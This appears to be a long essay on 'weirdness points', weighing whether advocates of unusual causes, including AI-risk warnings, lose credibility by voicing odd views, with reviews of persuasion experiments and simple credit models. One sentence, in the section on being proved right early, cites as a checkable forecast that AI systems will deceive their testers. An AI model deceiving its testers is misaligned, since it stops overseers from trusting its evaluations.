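Grace's seventh model, which treats weirdness as honesty, is about the harm of staying silent. The other six are about the drawbacks of being odd. Of these, only the status model clearly implies a single budget that all of a person's odd views draw on. The divisive and signal models imply one under some conditions, and under the local model, it is best to accept all the drawbacks at once.

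### When an odd view helps

Several readers of *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely* objected that unusual views can raise a speaker's credibility. One wrote that sharing an unorthodox belief with people makes them much more likely to listen on other topics. Another sometimes wore a dress in public and thought it earned him points with socially progressive people, who were already the most open to his opinions. A third argued that someone who has given you one uncommon true belief deserves a hearing on their other uncommon beliefs. This reader thought that people who reason this way do most of effective altruism's good, so it might be worth driving away quite a few others to attract them.

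The reply in the thread was that these arguments give a speaker reasons to spend weirdness points at times, but do not rule out a loss of credibility from doing so. That seems right for most audiences. Voicing an unusual belief helps a speaker only if the listener already shares it or has found out that it is true, and between strangers neither is usually the case.

The objection has more force where an audience values unusual views for their own sake. A commenter argued that a radical idea first needs influential supporters, and that such people judge ideas by their content. He cited the investor Peter Thiel, who likes to ask people for a belief of theirs that almost nobody shares. Someone like that would find a speaker with no strange opinions dull. When Hurford answered that famous people have more freedom to be odd, the commenter replied, fairly, that he had been talking about how to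 persuade such people, not how to behave like them.

Much of this disagreement is about which audience matters. Hurford was picturing an ordinary effective altruist talking to friends, and his critic was picturing a few wealthy or brilliant people who might take up the cause. For a small movement in 2014, those few people may well have mattered more.

A stronger objection to the idea of a common pool is that "weird" lumps several judgements together. The reader who raised it went through Hurford's own examples. A punk-rock vegan seems unserious because he hasn't given up any self-expression to look professional. Someone who advocates both cryonics and open borders seems untrustworthy because she apparently doesn't form beliefs in the normal way, and the reader thought most people are probably right, by their own standards, to trust her less. Someone who demands a basic income when he could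 get looser zoning laws seems unrealistic, which makes him a poor political ally.

If these are separate judgements, an unusual haircut need not make people less tolerant of an unusual policy proposal. Wearing a suit could help the vegan, but it would not help the person asking for a basic income. Only untrustworthiness clearly carries over from one topic to another, because it concerns how the speaker forms beliefs in general. An advocate who wants to warn about superintelligence should then worry less about her clothes than about other opinions that make her judgement look bad.

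### Scientists who take sides

Most experiments on whether taking a stand lowers credibility have studied scientists, especially climate scientists. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the most cited one in 2014 and published it in 2017. According to Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 Americans read a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, either a climate scientist or a television meteorologist, and then one of six Facebook posts in his name. In the mildest post, he reported that atmospheric carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. In others, he added the risks of climate change, weighed up two policies, or called for action in general terms. In the last two, he demanded a specific policy, which was limits on power plant emissions in one and more nuclear power plants in the other.

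Only the nuclear post lowered Wilson's credibility with readers. Slightly more than half of Americans opposed building nuclear plants, and the researchers suspected that readers thought he was using climate change as an excuse to promote them. A co-author described some of the experiment's limits in The Conversation. Wilson was an older white man, which fits the stereotype of a scientist and may have given him more freedom to advocate. He said nothing openly partisan, and people saw only a post advertising his interview. Conservatives found him less credible than other readers did, whether or not he advocated anything.

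The same group covered more topics in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), in which 2,453 Americans read a newspaper opinion piece by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version gave only information about the danger. A second added a mild proposal for a law, such as signs about handwashing in restaurants, and a third added a controversial one, such as compulsory flu shots for all Americans every year. The table shows the change in Wilson's credibility, on an eight-point scale, compared with the information-only version. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

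| Topic | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 |

Advocacy raised Wilson's credibility in three cases and lowered it in one, the flu shots. Controversy doesn't fully explain the exception, because readers rated the climate proposal almost as controversial (3.51 against 3.64 out of 5) and it didn't lower his credibility. Perhaps people mind more when a proposal involves an injection they would get themselves.

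van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, used the same measure of credibility in the Netherlands and found a gain. They gave 996 people a text about replacing garden tiles with plants, written either neutrally or as advocacy. Readers found the advocate more credible overall, and especially more sensitive and caring towards society. However, they were no more likely to feel called to action. The advocate's text also admitted uncertainty and described how he had removed the tiles from his own garden, and either of these might have won readers over without any advocacy.

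None of the positions that left credibility intact in these experiments is weird. Many people want lower emissions, and few object to plants. The experiments show that a scientist can express an opinion in public without losing credibility, unless many readers dislike the opinion. In 2014, a warning that AI might wipe out humanity was probably closer to the nuclear post than to the handwashing signs. Even so, the loss over flu shots was modest, at about a quarter of the standard deviation in people's ratings.

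Odd conduct may do more harm. Two recent studies of scientists who protest seem to contradict each other on this. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) showed 2,856 Americans a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling, either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, and in others he joined it. Joining did not seem to lower trust in him, though the evidence for no difference was weak. There was very strong evidence that his involvement did not change trust in environmental scientists in general. His involvement didn't turn people against drilling either.

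Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, found that activism did reduce scientists' credibility. They pointed out that earlier experiments had compared different kinds of public engagement but left out scientists who stay away from activism. Dablander and colleagues, for instance, did not ask people about a version of Dr Fraser who stayed out of the protest.

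In the first study, 491 Americans read about two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and one who gave public lectures and interviews. They rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 against 5.65 out of 7) and slightly more hypocritical, but agreed with both about equally. In the second study, 636 people compared a scientist arrested for blocking a railway with one who taught and organised lectures. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the credibility of the arrested scientist's findings at 6.71 and the other's at 8.15. They also trusted the arrested scientist's whole field less, by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale.

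Everyone in these studies read both profiles, which made the contrast obvious and may have exaggerated it. The result still fits Hanson's belief that defiant behaviour harms a reputation more than odd ideas do. The scientist who blocked a train lost much more credibility than the one who wrote to a politician, though even the arrested scientist kept a fairly good rating.

The two studies also bear on whether "weird" is one judgement or several. The scientist who went to rallies was rated slightly less competent, but not measurably less moral or friendly. The arrested scientist was rated lower on expertise, integrity and benevolence. Mild oddness may therefore hurt a single judgement, while more extreme behaviour sets off the halo effect that Hurford described.

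Averages hide how much audiences differ. The arrest was associated with a 1.81-point drop in credibility among participants who did not call themselves activists and a 0.78-point drop among those who did. Thürmer and colleagues also cite a survey conducted just before and after the 2017 March for Science, which found that liberals' opinions of scientists improved while conservatives' worsened. This is an example of Grace's divisive model, and an average across both groups could easily be near zero.

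None of these experiments has the same speaker express two odd views, so none of them tests the common pool directly. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* comes closer. It found that learning of the journal *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden for president lowered trust in the journal, especially among Donald Trump's supporters, and lowered trust in scientists generally. Trust rose little or not at all among Biden's supporters to offset the loss.

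The researcher then showed people a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Participants who had read about the endorsement were slightly less inclined to believe it, but the difference was not statistically significant. So the endorsement reduced trust in the journal, but little of that loss carried over to a different subject. If credibility were a single pool shared across subjects, more of the loss should have carried over. But most Americans had made up their minds about climate change long before, and people hearing a strange claim for the first time might rely more on what they think of the speaker.

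### Warnings about AI

Some critics of talk about AI existential risk assume a different kind of budget, in which the public has a limited amount of worry to give to AI. They think stories about extinction divert that worry from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about catastrophe, a second saw five about present harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

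The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second study, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the third study, which was larger, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Regardless of which headlines they read, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

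This is fairly good evidence against a fixed budget of worry, at least over the few minutes that such an experiment lasts. It is weaker evidence about whether speakers lose credibility, because newspaper-style headlines have no advocate whose reputation could suffer, and a reader who raises her estimate of the danger might still distrust anyone who talks about it.

Other recent studies also measured opinions of the danger, not of the person describing it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk in March 2026 on how likely they thought a catastrophe was and how much priority the world should give to preventing one. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment on wording in which one group read articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI. The researchers included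 that group to check that a single sitting of reading could shift opinions at all. They evidently expected alarming articles to have an effect if anything did, rather than to be simply dismissed.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers accept that the danger of extinction is real, and they want to mobilise the public themselves, so they had a practical reason to find out what works. Their result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a headline can make people somewhat more worried without making them write to a politician.

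Trippenbach and colleagues argue that existential risk did poorly because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They don't attribute the result to weirdness, so it is weaker evidence than it first seems for Hurford's advice to prefer ordinary proposals that are almost as good. They also report that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, which is a lot of agreement for a view that is supposed to damage its holder's credibility. People may find the warning believable and still prefer not to think about it.

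If that is the main obstacle, an advocate could save weirdness points by giving up cryonics, open borders and unusual shoes, and the listener would be just as reluctant to think about dying. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted a nuclear war and affected public opinion and policy. They argue that it worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. On this account, people should find warnings about AI easier to absorb as they see AI systems do serious harm, whatever else the advocate believes.

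## Is the stock of credibility scarce and fixed?

Critics of the weirdness-points rule have mostly attacked its third premise, that the pool of tolerance is small and the speaker can't enlarge it. Hurford gave no argument for this and soon conceded that people can earn points. But the word "set" in his title runs together four different claims, and an objection to one of them may leave the others standing:

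- The stock is limited now. On a given day, an audience will put up with only so much oddness from a speaker.
- It cannot grow. Nothing the speaker does will raise that amount.
- It belongs to one person. Nobody else can add to it or use it up.
- Prices do not change. A given view uses up the same amount whenever the speaker voices it, and whoever else is voicing it.

Few people would dispute that the stock of credibility is limited on a given day. The claims about growth, ownership and prices are all false as general rules, but some are closer to the truth than others, and how quickly the stock can grow matters a good deal.

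### A quota or a price

One reader of *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely* objected only to the title. This reader thought people can voice as many odd views as they like, but that they get less attention the more they voice, a tradeoff that is sometimes worth making. The reader worried that people who took the title literally would think they had to become more ordinary in one way whenever they became odder in another.

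Another commenter agreed, but found this less interesting than Hurford's analogy and suggested that everyone has a weirdness budget, which some people can safely exceed. In this commenter's view, the head of a major organisation should stay under budget. A researcher with no public role can exceed it if allies later clarify and soften the researcher's arguments.

The advice to an advocate depends on whether she has a fixed quota of odd views or simply loses some credibility with each one. Suppose an economist has spent most of a dinner party defending open borders, and a guest asks what she thinks of cryonics. Under a quota, she has used up her allowance and should change the subject. Without one, she should consider how much this guest's opinion of her matters and how much an honest answer would hurt it. The earlier sums about a hundred listeners assumed there was no quota, since the advocate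 was always free to add cryonics.

A quota is the better description when one more mistake would be final. In Hollander's theory, a member whose credit reaches zero is out of the group, and an employee on probation is in a similar position. Time also sets a quota. One reader cited G. K. Chesterton's remark that a man has to be orthodox about most things if he is to have time to preach his heresy. Unfamiliar ideas often take several steps to explain, and listeners get tired. A half-hour meeting with a legislator probably has room for only one such idea, however credible the legislator finds the visitor. This time limit may be the best reason to raise one strange idea at a time.

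### Ways of earning more

Readers of the post gave examples of people enlarging their own stock. One thought Yudkowsky had earned points with his popular Harry Potter story. The same reader had noticed that being efficient at work and helpful to workmates let him be odder before they considered him a "loonie". Another found that people were much more receptive to his weird ideas after he learned to dress well. Writers could also add to their stock by borrowing standing from prestigious institutions, as Branwen suggests.

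These methods don't work everywhere. The helpful colleague warned that points earned at work are no use outside it. Another reader pointed out that the Harry Potter story lost Yudkowsky points with anyone who hadn't read the books and found fantasy weird. One objection to the advice on clothes was that academics who dress casually are showing that they don't need to impress anyone.

The best defence of scarcity came from a commenter who accepted that the stock could grow. Some supporters of once-strange causes had become very rich, and their donations of tens of millions of dollars made those causes look more respectable. But the commenter added that people can't increase the stock as fast as they like, so they can still use it up too quickly and hurt their reputations. Writing a popular novel, for example, would take too long for an advocate who needs a minister's trust within days.

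### "Warnings on Weirdness"

"Warnings on Weirdness", posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2020, argued that the title of Hurford's post was dangerous in itself. The writer respected the post but thought that talk of a "set amount" encouraged austerity, and compared it to the belief, held for most of history, that the amount of wealth was fixed. Once people believed in progress, they invested, and wealth grew. The writer argued that a movement convinced it can't win more tolerance for new ideas will likewise never try to.

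The essay's two main examples are Elon Musk and the video game designer Hideo Kojima. Musk's reusable rockets and electric cars were strange ideas, but after a few of his strange ideas worked, people soon became more willing to believe in the next one. Kojima made a bizarre game about a postal worker who hikes, and every keen player the writer knew assumed it would be good because Kojima had made it. The writer concludes that people who feel short of weirdness points should work on winning their audience's confidence, after which they will have little need to ration them.

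Both men sold things that customers could test. People can see whether a rocket lands, and anyone who doubts a game can play it for an hour. Someone who warns about superintelligence can't offer a comparable test. The essay also leaves out the many people with equally strange ideas whose products failed. It even mentions, with an "if", Musk's commitment to fully self-driving cars in 2020, which he did not meet.

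The essay's advice on presentation is more useful to someone with only a warning to offer. The writer advises speakers to explain why the world would make less sense if the strange idea were false. For instance, cryonics can be presented as a gift to future archaeologists, and an AI disaster as another in humanity's record of industrial and wartime disasters. The writer's model is Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that he could imagine his mother reading it and nodding along, without ever becoming alarmed. A speaker who does this well uses up less credibility on the same idea, but doesn't gain any.

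The essay also warns that people who hide odd ideas to suit an audience may come to share the audience's dislike of those ideas. The writer doubted that a group can pretend to be something for long without becoming it, and expected that an effective altruism movement that tried to look normal would lose patience with people like Robin Hanson.

Emery Cooper, commenting on Hurford's post, described a more personal harm. Cooper had always been rather weird, partly for reasons outside anyone's control, and had taken comfort in the thought that being liked was not the point of doing good. The idea of weirdness points removed that comfort by suggesting that every odd habit damaged the movement and so made the world worse. Cooper thought the word "set" was especially harmful because it implies that people who look unusual, or whose minds work differently from most, have used up much of their allowance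 before they speak. If worrying about this makes them more awkward, the rule may create the impression it is meant to prevent. Cooper still thought the idea useful for people going into policy or very public work.

### Being early and right

Contrary to the advice to keep quiet, people who voice an unusual view early may gain more credibility than they lost if others later learn that the view was correct. "Warnings on Weirdness" gives the example of Bill Gates, who warned about a pandemic before Covid-19 and could afterwards point to his speeches. The writer thought effective altruists could gain "massive quantities of credibility" by warning of other strange but inevitable events.

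The condition for this to work is simple. Let *C* be the credit a speaker loses by voicing the view now, *G* the credit she gains if events prove her right, and *p* the probability that they do. Considering credibility alone, she should speak early if

*p* × *G* > *C*.

Suppose she would lose 6 credits by stating the view now and gain 30 later if proved right. She breaks even if her chance of being proved right is 20%. At 30%, she can expect to gain 9 credits for the 6 she loses. But if she would lose another 5 credits by being proved wrong, the 70% chance of that adds 3.5 to her expected loss. The total is then 9.5 credits, more than the 9 she can expect to gain, so speaking early is no longer worthwhile.

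The condition is easy to misuse. The essay calls the events "inevitable", which in effect sets *p* at 1, and people with odd beliefs tend to be overconfident in them. *G* can also be smaller than hoped, as it was for Hanson's contrarians, who were right but still lost much of the credit to newcomers.

Timing is a bigger problem. A speaker needs the credit before the decision she wants to influence, so *p* should be the probability that events prove her right by then. If a legislature will vote in three years, and only a third of her 30% chance of being proved right falls before the vote, *p* is 10%. She can then expect to gain 3 credits in time for the vote, half of what she loses by speaking.

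If an existential catastrophe proved AI risk advocates right, there might be nobody left to give them credit. They would also struggle to get credit for preventing one, just as an engineer who persuades a city to reinforce a bridge can't show that it would have fallen down. Advocates can therefore gain credit mainly from smaller predictions that people can check sooner, such as a forecast that AI systems will deceive their testers within two years. Even then, a sceptic can accept that the forecast was right and deny that it has much to do with extinction.

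All of this concerns credibility alone. A speaker might reasonably accept a loss of credibility if the warning could prevent a disaster.

### Credit on loan

Allies may share a stock of credibility, since they seem able to add to one another's. The commenter who wanted researchers to use up more credibility than they had and let allies make up the shortfall suggested that Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees had made Yudkowsky's arguments more appealing by putting their academic prestige behind them. On Hollander's theory this would be efficient, since a person of high standing loses less credit than a marginal one for the same deviation.

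The commenter called his account only "a plausible narrative", and other explanations are possible. Bostrom may have persuaded people by writing in a style academics were used to, rather than by lending the ideas his prestige. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to show people the same text under different names.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the closest thing to a test on AI experts, but it did not do that. Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety and got 111 responses. Each participant rated nine statements about AI, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and rated the statements again. One passage was by Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The others were an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine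 article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. The experts received Russell's passage best, but none of the four reliably changed their views.

The survey had fewer than thirty readers per passage, so it could have detected only a large change. The passages also differed in much more than their authors' fame. Still, the survey doesn't support the hope that a famous author will win over people who know the field.

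Trippenbach and colleagues were also doubtful about the effect on the public. Authority figures have issued many well-publicised warnings since the launch of ChatGPT, but the researchers saw little strong evidence that these had increased public interest in regulating AI. Lent prestige could still make a view respectable enough for a civil servant to raise in a meeting, even if it did nothing to make voters care about it.

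### Prices that move

Hurford gave universal basic income as an example of a policy too weird to be worth advocating. In 2016, a reader pointed out that Switzerland had since held a referendum on a basic income, which failed, and that Finland and the start-up investor Y Combinator were planning or running trials. In a European survey that April, 58% of people had at least some familiarity with the idea and 64% said they would vote for it. Someone who had given up on basic income in 2014 to save weirdness points would have done so just before the idea became less weird to advocate.

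The reader admitted it was unclear how well anyone could have foreseen this. How much credibility a speaker loses by voicing a weird view can also depend on what they have already said, as it does for the opponent of the minimum wage in Grace's *The economy of weirdness*.

Advocates can also come to lose more credibility for the same statement. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of attacks on former AI company employees, organisations and public figures who warn about AI. After a resignation went viral, the attackers accused them of running a paid influence campaign, and Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups were spreading the accusation. Johnston is an AI safety advocate and so hardly neutral, but he grants that well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI and that people should be sceptical of any powerful interest.

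This happened in September 2026, when two countries already had bills to ban superintelligent AI. The warning had become much less strange, but people who voiced it were now accused of being paid to do so. Looking normal doesn't protect them from that accusation, and a good suit and a prestigious employer might even make it more believable.

### Do extremists make moderates look ordinary?

One of Hurford's commenters argued that very weird people make everyone else seem less weird. Vegans do this for vegetarians, and people who want to ban smoking everywhere do it for people who only want to ban it indoors. The commenter therefore encouraged altruists to be as radical as possible, even if they persuaded nobody themselves. On this view, a radical advocate who seems to be failing may be doing more good than a respectable one.

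More extreme advocates of a cause can change how much support its moderates get, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Support could rise because the contrast makes the moderates look reasonable, or fall because people judge the whole movement by its extremists.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments designed to find out which happens. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group and then about a second, moderate one, whose description was the same for everybody. The researchers varied the first group's agenda and tactics independently. The group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to the use of animals for food. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks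 and in some cases advocated violence.

When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, support rose from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 of a standard deviation. People saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. It made no difference whether participants were Republicans, Democrats or independents.

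But the first group's agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. In the first experiment, people identified a little more with the moderate group after reading about the radical agenda, but this did not recur in the second. The commenter's examples, such as total smoking bans and a basic income, were mostly about agendas, and the weirdness-points rule is also largely about what people say they believe. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that voicing an extreme view makes milder views easier to voice.

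In the animal rights experiment, the extreme agenda reduced support for the group that held it by 1.93 points, about twice the 0.95-point drop caused by radical tactics. The tactics lost the radicals about four times as much support as they gained for the moderates, while the agenda gained the moderates no measurable support.

Simpson and colleagues warned that their design made a contrast more likely, because people read about one group immediately after the other. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* describes a less artificial test, based on a real protest. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the study as a journal article in 2024. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week by climbing onto its gantries. The researchers had advance notice, so they surveyed a representative sample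 of the public just before the protests and 1,415 of the same people again afterwards.

Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9% between the two surveys. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased most also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth, but they were no more willing to sign a petition for it, donate or attend an event. Support for climate policies also rose, but not more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, though this could easily have been chance.

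The United Nations climate conference took place at the same time, and Social Change Lab thought news coverage of it was largely responsible for the rise in policy support. The conference might also explain the gain for Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replied that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not for climate policies, which suggests that the protests had a separate effect. This is reasonable, but people were not randomly assigned to hear about the protest, and the survey itself prompted them to think of the two organisations together.

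Other experiments have been less encouraging. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people fake newspaper articles about protests. The radicals increased support for the moderates in a British study about university catering, but in an American study about fracking, the radicals themselves lost support instead. The largest experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, used a representative sample of 8,001 French people. The researchers compared a control group with people who read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. They found no evidence that the extreme actions helped a more moderate climate group.

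| Study | Participants | Cause | Result for the moderate group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simpson and colleagues, first experiment | 1,116 | Animal rights | Small gain from radical tactics, none from a radical agenda |
| Simpson and colleagues, second experiment | 1,656 | Climate | Small gain from radical tactics, none from a radical agenda |
| Social Change Lab | 1,415 | Climate | Small gain, linked to awareness of the radicals |
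| Dasch and colleagues, first study | 485 | University catering | Gain |
| Dasch and colleagues, second study | 455 | Fracking | Main effect was a loss for the radicals |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 | Climate | No gain |

Researchers also disagree about whether radicals damage the cause itself. In the French experiment, extreme actions reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme actions reduced it further. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports that extreme tactics reduced support for the cause in three experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and protests against Donald Trump. The researchers counted inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property, so speech alone can be extreme in this sense.

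Simpson and colleagues, by contrast, found no loss of support for wider animal rights or climate goals. Nylund and colleagues, whose work is covered in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), found none either. They showed descriptions of protests to 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, who directed their anger at the activists and not at the climate movement. But a sample of that size could easily miss a small loss, and the French sample was more than ten times as large. The safest conclusion is that radicals greatly reduce support for themselves, reduce support for their cause slightly or not at all, and sometimes slightly increase support for moderates.

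Nobody seems to have run an experiment of this kind on AI, though the movement now has a radical wing. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, reports a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates consider the danger and how open they are to drastic measures. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a lockdown at OpenAI's San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by someone linked to the protest group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI, another protest group, condemned violence. Simpson and colleagues expected moderates to gain more when they distance themselves from radicals, and less when opponents persuade the public that the two are the same.

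It is doubtful that the climate results apply to AI risk advocacy. People can only compare moderates with radicals they have heard of, and 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil by the end of the motorway protests. PauseAI's demands are radical, but its tactics are fairly conventional. If agendas matter as little as they did in these experiments, neither PauseAI nor an academic who politely predicts human extinction on television will make more moderate advocates sound much more reasonable.

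### Spending faster than earning

A stock of credibility can run out even if it can grow, as the example of Ana and Ben, the two newcomers to the hospital committee, shows. Under the example's invented rules, Ana had 22 credits after three months of good work. A startling proposal lost her 6 credits, or 12 if her balance was below 15. She earned 4 credits in a month without such a proposal and 3 in a month with one. Suppose that from the fourth month on, she makes a new and equally startling proposal either every month or every second month.

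| End of month | A proposal every month | A proposal every second month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 22 | 22 |
| 4 | 19 | 19 |
| 5 | 16 | 23 |
| 6 | 13 | 20 |
| 7 | 4 | 24 |
| 8 | Out of the group | 21 |

At the slower pace, Ana can go on shocking the committee indefinitely, and her credit still rises slightly from one cycle to the next. At the faster pace, she runs out of credit within five months. She loses only 3 credits a month at first, which looks sustainable, but once her standing has slipped, she loses 9 a month for the same behaviour.

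An advocate might try to recover credibility by dropping some of her proposals, but one of Hurford's readers warned that when people see someone take back strange ideas, they conclude that she never had much evidence for them and trust her less on her next one.

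## Is holding back free?

If taking back a strange idea damages a speaker's credibility, she may be tempted never to voice it. The case for budgeting depends on such silence doing little harm, because a speaker who budgets keeps quiet about nearly every belief that others would find odd. Hurford described at length what people lose by voicing unusual views, but said very little about what they lose by hiding them.

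His readers responded to this within days, and most of them accepted part of the rule. In April 2015, Ozy Frantz published a response, "On Weird Points", on the blog Thing of Things. A commenter on *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely* recommended Frantz's post, saying it pointed out serious limitations in the idea without necessarily disagreeing with it.

### Views that explain each other

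Grace's model of weirdness as honesty gives the fullest list of the downsides of staying silent. She noticed that people who limit how weird they seem end up with a collection of views they keep secret. Some actively deceive others, for example by claiming to have no unspeakable opinions when they do. Most leave a false impression without saying anything untrue.

One of her examples is cryonics. Someone who recommends freezing the dead, and says no more, seems to expect that doctors will one day repair and revive a frozen body. If they add that they think computers will eventually be able to run human minds, cryonics looks less ambitious, because only the information in the brain would have to survive. The second view makes the first easier to accept, but under Hurford's rule they would leave it out as one odd view too many. A budget that scores each view separately can't represent this effect.

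Advocates who hide their reasons also look erratic when they change causes. Grace imagined an advocate who campaigns for aid to poor countries and then suddenly switches to space travel. The switch would look consistent if she had said all along that she wanted to do the most good per dollar and was still comparing causes. Effective altruists are especially exposed to this problem because comparing causes is central to their method.

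Perhaps the most serious harm is that listeners can't correct a view they never hear. If Grace spent most of her time thinking about how to improve her life, but wrote as if she cared only about puzzles in social science, her readers could help her only with the puzzles. If odd views are even weak evidence of careless thinking, as Hanson's argument implies, a speaker who hides her oddest beliefs is hiding the ones most likely to be wrong. She can still test them on friends, but her friends probably share them.

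Grace didn't think these considerations settled the matter. She said each applies only some of the time, and she suspected that hiding things is easier than it sounds. People are bad at drawing inferences, so abstract language might be enough to conceal most controversial statements.

### Losing track of what is true

An early critic on the Effective Altruism Forum was happy for advocates to dress better, which is cheap and useful, but he worried that they might lose track of what is true while making their ideas palatable. That could make their advocacy useless or harmful, he wrote. He also doubted that many people need reminding to seek approval, and thought that excessive conformity lets people collectively numb themselves to problems like poverty and existential risk.

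When someone raised a similar worry on LessWrong, another reader replied that the rule is about what to emphasise, not what to believe. The critic accepted the distinction but thought people might unintentionally go from one to the other.

A third commenter then argued that people should deliberately do what the critic feared and give up unimportant beliefs for the greater good. A vegan who also disapproves of making people wear suits could drop the objection to suits and have more success promoting veganism. The commenter thought that only pretending to drop it would fail, because organisations can spot people who fake. The critic answered that people rely on their beliefs about the world to judge which strategies work. Someone who has distorted those beliefs to fit in is therefore less able to tell whether the sacrifice was worth it, and may feel no less confident.

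Nobody in the exchange offered evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible. Lumen Learning's *Attitudes and Persuasion*, a psychology text, explains that people want their attitudes and behaviour to align, and feel pressure to stay consistent after even a small commitment. An advocate who spends years giving the moderate version of her views makes many such commitments to it.

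### When listeners find out

One LessWrong reader suggested that when someone proposes a weird idea you already hold, you can earn weirdness points by hiding that you agree and letting them "convince" you in public. Another reader took this further and proposed winning people over to an unpopular idea by pretending to be undecided about it, which others called plain lying.

The second reader replied that he would be saying nothing false and that nobody could check his state of mind. His critics thought people often sense that something is off, a claim Soares has since made about evasive talk of AI danger. They added that listeners don't need proof and that a reputation for honesty is hard to regain. If a religious woman learned that an atheist had faked a crisis of faith to undermine hers, her fellow believers would tell her that all atheists do this. The advocate's allies would then lose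 credibility too, though they had done nothing.

These critics relied on their own experience, and the reader they were arguing with said he could rarely tell a plausible lie from the truth. But even a listener who can't spot a lie can learn what a speaker really thinks from the speaker's friends or old blog posts.

The longer she hides a view, the more chances people have to discover it. Let *C* again be the credit she loses by voicing the view now, *D* the credit she loses if people find out that she hid it, and *q* the chance of that in any one year. If *q* stays the same, the chance that they find out within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and hiding the view is the worse choice for her credibility once

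*D* × (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ) > *C*.

Suppose *C* is 6, *D* is 20 and *q* is 5%. Over five years, the chance of discovery is about 23%, so she can expect to lose about 4.5 credits by hiding the view, less than *C*. Over seven years, the chance is about 30% and the expected loss just exceeds *C*. On these invented numbers, someone with one meeting next week should keep quiet, while someone who plans to work with the same officials for a decade should tell them early.

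*D* can also be small. If her colleagues find out that she has signed up for cryonics, they may tease her, but few will feel deceived, because it had nothing to do with them. If *D* is no larger than *C*, staying silent is always better on this count. *D* is large when the hidden view was her real reason for asking them to do something.

Tailoring a message to each audience carries a similar risk. One commenter imagined arguing for the same basic income policy to two groups, talking to liberals about the poor and to conservatives about responsibility and family. He expected both groups to see him as a "duplicitous snake" once they heard about the other speech. Someone replied that he should choose one audience that suits him and stick to it. That avoids the problem, but it doesn't work for an advocate who needs votes from two parties.

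### Asking for less than one wants

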